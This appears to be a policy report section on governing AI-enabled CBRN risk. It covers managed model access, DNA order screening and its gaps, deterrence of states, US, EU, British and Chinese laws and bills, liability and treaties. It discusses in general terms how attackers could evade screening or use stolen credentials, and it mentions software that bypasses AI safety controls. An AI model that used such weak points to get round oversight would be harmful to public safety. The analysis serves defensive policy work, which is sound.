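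Someone can also steal an approved scientist's login. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports that some recent misuse involved business customers' stolen or misappropriated credentials, which are hard to detect without monitoring. Because customers objected to data retention, Anthropic plans to store the records in cloud systems that the customer controls, starting in autumn 2026. That could protect privacy and still allow checks for misuse. An office should ask whether investigators can get the records when the customer is under suspicion.

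A larger programme also has more accounts that can be stolen. Suppose a provider approves 500 organisations with 40 users each, and thieves take over one account in 1,000 every year. They would steal 20 accounts a year, any of which could give them access to the less restricted model. With 50 organisations, they would steal two. The theft rate is invented, but the example shows why an organisation should list only the few people who need the model instead of enrolling its whole staff.

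### Screening DNA orders

DNA suppliers that screen their orders compare each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. If a match is worrying, they may ask for proof that the customer's institution is legitimate and for signed approval from its biosafety officer. These checks are stricter than those Carter and Butchello recommend for the highest-risk AI tools, which is reasonable because the supplier hands over physical material.

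Screening can catch a customer who downloaded an open-weight model, stole a hosted one or used no AI at all. This makes it the most useful backup for the controls on models, and its value grows as open models improve.

Screening has gaps, though. In one study Rivera cites, several popular screening programs missed more than 10% of dangerous sequences that AI had redesigned, and their developers then updated them. Programs that look for similarity to known sequences will keep having this problem, so Rivera wants research into predicting what a sequence does. Private tests have also found that some suppliers screen badly or not at all. Laboratories can increasingly buy benchtop machines that make DNA, so the manufacturers of those machines need to screen as well.

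Legal requirements for screening were weak when Rivera reviewed them in September 2025. American suppliers screened voluntarily, and no federal agency had the authority to audit them. A voluntary system lets a careful attacker choose the supplier with the weakest screening. The White House science office had issued a screening framework in 2024 and was revising it under a May 2025 executive order. Britain had published guidance, and New Zealand was considering legislation. An office that plans to rely on screening should confirm whether its own country now requires it and who tests the suppliers.

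Screening and managed access are also less independent than they look. Suppose controls on models stop 80% of would-be attackers and screening stops 90% of the rest. Then 2% get past both:

0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02

But Carter and Butchello borrowed many of their checks from DNA suppliers, so an insider who satisfies the model's provider will probably satisfy the supplier too. If screening stopped only half the people who passed the earlier checks, 10% would get through. Suppliers should therefore put effort into examining the sequence itself, whoever ordered it.

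### Blocking individuals and deterring states

RAND's strategy needs all four of its layers (information, materials, detection and response) because attackers differ in what can stop them.

A lone attacker has few alternatives. If a model refuses to help, an access programme turns them down and a DNA supplier queries the order, each setback delays them and gives someone a chance to notice. Imperfect controls can still work, because the attacker may lack the skill to get around even a mediocre one.

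A state can get around controls on both models and DNA because it can make its own. Banning a user may not work either, since the operator of the platform in Anthropic's May 2026 case was back within days. States have to be deterred by convincing them that others would trace an attack to them and respond.

Most of that work belongs to intelligence agencies, public-health laboratories and diplomats. An AI office can help by making sure providers keep usable records of their most capable biology models and know whom to call about a suspicious project. It should judge access programmes mainly by how well they stop individuals and small groups. Trained groups with real credentials will remain the hardest case, because they can pass many of the checks that stop a lone novice and may not fear retaliation the way a government would.

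## Putting the controls into law

Most current law requires developers to disclose what they do about CBRN risk. As of December 2026, the EU can order a dangerous general-purpose model off its market, and China controls which chatbots can be offered to the public. No American or British law makes a developer wait for a government review before releasing a model. Bills in the US Congress would require such a review in the US. This is the most valuable addition they offer, because a power to halt a model achieves little once its weights are public.

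Nearly all of these rules leave out specialised biological models, and no country has an effective way to control model weights published in another country. The last two rows of the table describe bills that Congress has not passed.

| Regime | Stage it reaches | Who can stop a release | Specialised biological models | Foreign open weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Training (notice only), release, deployment | European Commission | Probably not covered | Covered, but hard to enforce |
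| California, New York and Illinois | Release and deployment | Nobody in California or New York | Not covered in California or New York | Hard to enforce |
| US order 14409 | Before release, if the developer agrees | Nobody | Not covered | Not covered |
| Britain | Before release, if the developer agrees | Nobody | No duty | No duty |
| China | Before a public service opens | Internet regulator | No specific duty | Mostly not covered |
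| American AI Security Act | Before release | National Security Agency, until a deadline | Depends on later rules | Hard to enforce |
| FRONTIER Act | Release, deployment and the developer's own use | Commerce Secretary, if danger is imminent | Not covered | Hard to enforce |

### Europe

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice mostly means models above its compute limit. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the limit, or of learning that it will, so the Commission can find out about the model during training. The provider must also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

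The Code of Practice turns these duties into a procedure. It names CBRN weapons as one of four risks that signatories must always examine, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. A signatory sends the EU's AI Office a report when it puts a model on the market, but it doesn't have to wait for approval. Signing is optional, and in 2025 Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies that don't sign must still show that they comply with the Act.

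Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, a negligible amount for a company of that size.

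The Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk. A Chinese developer that offers a large enough open-weight model in the EU therefore has the same duties as OpenAI. If the developer ignored these duties, the Commission could press websites to stop hosting the model, but Europeans who had already downloaded it would keep their copies.

The Commission's powers are broad enough to cover CBRN risk in general-purpose models. But the Commission has difficulty knowing when to use them because providers' test results are hard to compare, as GovAI found in October.

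### The American states

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a report with each new frontier model. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January, is similar but sets the normal reporting deadline at 72 hours.

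Neither state requires an independent audit. Illinois passed S.B. 315, the first state requirement for annual third-party audits of frontier models, according to *AI: The Washington Report* from July 2026. An audit can catch a company that breaks its own safety rules, but it is less useful if those rules are weak, so an office should check what standard the auditors apply.

State laws are worth having because they make companies' promises public and penalize companies for breaking them. But a developer in California or New York can publish an accurate report describing serious CBRN risk and release the model the same day, and these laws give no state official the power to stop the release.

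### Voluntary review in the United States and Britain

Order 14409, the federal government's voluntary scheme, covers cyber abilities and not CBRN risk. The order, as published in the Federal Register, lets developers ask the government whether a model still in development is covered.

Voluntary review can start without a new law, and a company may share more with an agency that won't penalise it. Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, acknowledged that Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model showed that "good actors" will cooperate, but he said the country can't rely on every company doing so (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). A company that expects a bad result has the strongest reason to decline a test, so a voluntary scheme is most likely to miss the models that need testing.

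The US testing body, CAISI, also has a weak legal basis. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that Congress has never formally authorised it. A draft bill from June would have authorised it and given it $100 million a year.

Britain also relies on voluntary access to models. Its AI Security Institute has more experience of testing for CBRN risk than most governments, but no statute requires a developer to submit a model for testing or act on the results. Making or possessing a biological or chemical weapon is already a crime in Britain, whether or not the offender used AI, but those laws put no duty on the company whose model helped.

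### China

China's 2023 rules for generative AI require providers to pass a security assessment and register before opening a service that could influence public opinion. In practice, this gives the internet regulator a veto over public chatbots. The rules mainly cover content and social stability and don't set a CBRN capability threshold. China's national AI safety framework lists help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a risk, but it is non-binding guidance.

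The registration rules apply to services for the public in mainland China. They are poorly suited to model weights that a Chinese company publishes for people abroad to download, which is the case that most worries other governments. China could close this gap more easily than any other country because it has jurisdiction over the developers.

### The American AI Security Act

Gottheimer and Rep. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before its first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. Developers would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. According to MeriTalk, the NSA would check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical,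 biological or radiological weapons.

A review would last 30 days and could be extended once by another 30. After that, the developer could generally deploy the model only if it carried out the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model.

Thirty days is a reasonable length, since SecureBio took 18 days to assess GPT-6.2 Astra for biological risk. Waiting a year for a laboratory trial would keep useful models from millions of people because of a risk that is only suspected.

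The deadline protects developers from an agency that never decides, but it also means that a dangerous model can be approved because the agency lacks the staff to review it in time. As a hypothetical example, suppose the NSA has two teams, each reviewing one model at a time, and developers submit 30 models and major updates a year. At 30 days per review, the teams can finish about 24. If every review needs the extension, they can finish 12, and the other 18 are released unreviewed or wait in a queue. The agency's budget therefore matters as much as its legal power.

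Release by default is an acceptable compromise for hosted models, which the provider can restrict if a late review finds a problem, but not for open weights. The bill should let a developer offer the hosted version when the deadline passes but require it to hold back the weights until the review is finished. A stricter 2025 bill in Congress, described by Biometric Update, would have prohibited any deployment, including open-source release, unless the developer was complying with a federal evaluation programme.

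The NSA makes most sense as the reviewer for cyberattack risk. To judge the other risks, reviewers would need help from biologists, chemists and the Department of Energy's weapons specialists. MeriTalk's account of the bill does not mention nuclear weapons. This omission is less serious than leaving out biology would be, but only the government can test properly for nuclear risk, and adding it to the review would take few extra resources.

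The Commerce Department's definition of a covered model will determine whether the bill applies to specialised biological models. If the department copies the usual definition of a foundation model, genome models will be left out again. The bill would also be hard to enforce against a foreign company that publishes weights from abroad. Gottheimer's separate CHINA FIREWALL Act would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices, but terrorists could still download them on other devices.

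Gottheimer thinks private testers can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. He is right about classified threats. But much of the expertise in biology is outside government, so the NSA would probably need the same private testers as everyone else.

### The FRONTIER Act

The other main bill regulates how a company manages risk over time. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July. Its duties grow with the developer's size:

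- Every frontier developer would publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large developer would also publish a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and pay for a yearly audit of whether it followed the framework.
- A very large developer, which must have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, would also hire a licensed verification organisation to assess its safety continuously.

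The verifier's job is much more demanding than the auditor's. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires the verifier to judge whether the company's safeguards ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody can currently measure the benefits or the risk well enough to make that judgment, as the earlier break-even example for open weights showed. The Commerce Department would have to turn this requirement into something a verifier can check, such as a required safeguard for each capability threshold.

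Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, likes the bill because verifiers could compete to improve their methods and the government could revoke the licences of those whose work failed. This is a good way to deal with tests that quickly go out of date. But a company choosing its own verifier has a reason to prefer a lenient one. The bill includes conflict-of-interest rules and a yearly government report on verifiers' independence, both meant to limit this risk. Having the Commerce Department assign the verifier would be safer.

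The bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers assistance with CBRN weapons only if it is "not publicly available". It excludes information that people can find in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. California's law has nearly the same exclusion. Developers therefore can't claim the exclusion just because a rival's chatbot gives the same information, which is sensible. But Zhang and colleagues found that novices using models did far better than novices who had the whole public internet. The law should count help with finding, combining and correcting public information when tests show that it makes a large difference.

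#### The power to halt a model

The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last up to 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the government would have to justify the order there (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

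This is a much fairer process than the unpublished export letter that shut down two Anthropic models in June 2026. The Secretary would have to state the reasons for an order and the conditions for lifting it, and send a copy to Congress. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day.

"Imminent" may be too strict a test for biological risk, though. The bill defines it as "present or impending", which fits an AI agent that is already attacking a power grid. A model that slightly raises the chance of a pandemic every year may never pose a clearly imminent danger. The Secretary should also be able to act when a model crosses a named CBRN capability threshold and the developer lacks the safeguards that go with it.

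The bill treats publishing a model's weights as a substantial modification, so a company that released the weights of a hosted model would have to publish a new report. This is a useful detail that California's rules don't spell out. But the report can come out at the same time as the weights, when it is too late for anyone to act on it. Requiring the report 30 days before the weights would fix this, and the NSA review in Gottheimer's bill could take place during the same period.

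The bill would let officials raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. They need the opposite power to manage CBRN risk, because developers need less compute each year to reach a given ability. The bill also defines a foundation model much as California does, so it would not cover a small model trained on human viruses.

The FRONTIER Act and the American AI Security Act would work well together, because one provides for a review of each model before release and the other for checks on the company afterwards. If Congress has time to pass only one, the pre-release review would do more to reduce CBRN risk, provided the reviewers can hold back open-weight releases.

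### The biosecurity bills that OpenAI endorsed

In September OpenAI endorsed three bills that it said would help prevent AI from accelerating biological threats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats*. It also backed the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent evaluators.

None of the three biosecurity bills puts any duty on an AI developer. They are mainly about improving biological data and measurements:

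- The US Senate's *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026) would have a national laboratory build a single entry point to biological data, with several levels of access control. It authorises $500 million over five years.
- The US Senate's *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act* (2026) would have NIST set standards so that data from federally funded research are suitable for training AI models.
- The SCALE Biology Act would set up a measurement programme at NIST for engineering biology, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 8981, Standards and Calibration for American Leadership in Engineering Biology Act* (2026).

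The first bill could do a lot for security, because its tiered access could give the Biosecurity Data Levels proposed by Bloomfield and colleagues a legal basis and a budget. But the bill leaves the tiers to be defined later, and it guarantees only one seat on a 12-member advisory board to an expert in biosecurity research.

The second bill could make the problem worse. It would create a public database where agencies may publish datasets formatted for AI, but it sets no separate rules for dangerous pathogen data, so the government could pay to format data it should be protecting. Most biological data should be easy to use, so the bill needs only a short exemption for the top data levels.

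OpenAI sells a model for biologists, so it would benefit from better training data. That doesn't make the bills bad, and better data would also help vaccine researchers. But an office should count them as science policy with some security features. The separate bill to make DNA screening compulsory would do more to stop an attacker. Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft AI supported that bill in a letter.

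### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and the new members take their seats in January. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by then will lapse, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and cover AI systems that help build their successors.

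A Democratic majority is not enough to make review compulsory if the president objects. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats have at least 259 and 56, so they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. President Trump has dismissed calls for strong regulation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Both of the main bills have Republican sponsors, which gives them a more realistic chance of passing than most.

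Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes several other proposals, including the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep a way to shut down their systems. This would work for hosted models but not for downloaded copies. Another, from Senator Mark Warner, would prohibit software meant to bypass AI safety controls. The ban could make altered open-weight models harder to find, but it would need an exemption for safety testers, who have to remove safeguards to do their work.

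### Federal or state law

The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte argues that one national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. The argument is stronger for CBRN weapons than for most AI problems, because the federal government has the classified knowledge, the weapons laboratories and the intelligence on who might attack, most of which a state office can't get. Requiring a developer to file three versions of the same incident report also doesn't improve safety.

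States have passed binding laws while Congress has not. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier models, and its summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Most of the federal duties would start a year or more after the act passed. If it overrode the state laws immediately, developers could have fewer duties in the meantime than they have now.

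Trahan's reported change is better because a federal minimum would leave states free to do more. If the bill needs full preemption to win Republican votes, Congress should at least delay preemption until the federal duties are in force. States would still have a role in areas the bill leaves to them, such as how their own universities and hospitals use biological models.

### Liability or licensing

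Congress could also let developers release what they like and make them pay for any harm their models cause. Liability is attractive when the regulator knows less than the companies, because each developer would have to decide which precautions are worth the cost. WLRN cites a Politico report that a draft Senate bill would make AI companies legally responsible for mitigating their models' harms. Two other bills would let victims sue over hacking by AI agents but don't cover weapons.

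The threat of a lawsuit gives developers too little incentive to prevent a CBRN catastrophe. Suppose a pandemic killed a million people and a court valued each life at $10 million. The damages would be $10 trillion. A developer worth $500 billion would go bankrupt after paying 5% of that, so the threat of a lawsuit would make it take only that share of the harm into account. The victims would also have to prove that the attack would have failed without that developer's model, which would be hard if the attacker had used several models and a textbook. If the attacker had used a downloaded copy of the model, there might be no records of what it was used for.

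Liability is more useful for failures that happen before a disaster. A court can establish that a company ignored a test result, failed to protect its weights or lied to an auditor, and the company could pay the damages or fines. Liability is poorly suited to small academic developers. A university's lawyers might respond to vague liability rules by blocking the release of harmless protein models, while a group with nothing to lose from a lawsuit could still release a dangerous one.

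A licensing requirement applies before harm occurs, but a general one has the drawbacks already described for training runs. Congress should require licences only for training on the most dangerous pathogen data and for publishing the weights of a model that has crossed a CBRN threshold. Everyone else under oversight can instead be held liable for false reports and careless security.

### International agreements

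National laws will keep failing to control open-weight models released abroad unless the main countries agree on when to withhold model weights. Existing weapons treaties offer only a starting point. The Biological Weapons Convention bans making biological weapons, no matter how they were designed, but it has no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors for chemical stocks and factories, but they have no authority over AI models. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires every country to have laws that stop non-state groups from getting CBRN weapons, so a government could cite it to justify regulating models that help those groups get them.

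In September 2025 President Trump told the UN that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. The system would look for cheating by states, but it would not limit what AI models can do for terrorists.

Adding AI to either convention would take years and require the consent of almost every country. A separate agreement could be much smaller, because few companies can train a model near the higher CBRN thresholds. The United States and China would have to agree on a test, a result that would bar developers from releasing a model's weights, and a way to confirm that the other country's developers had run the test. Neither would have to reveal its classified questions if they used a shared set of questions about harmless substitutes.
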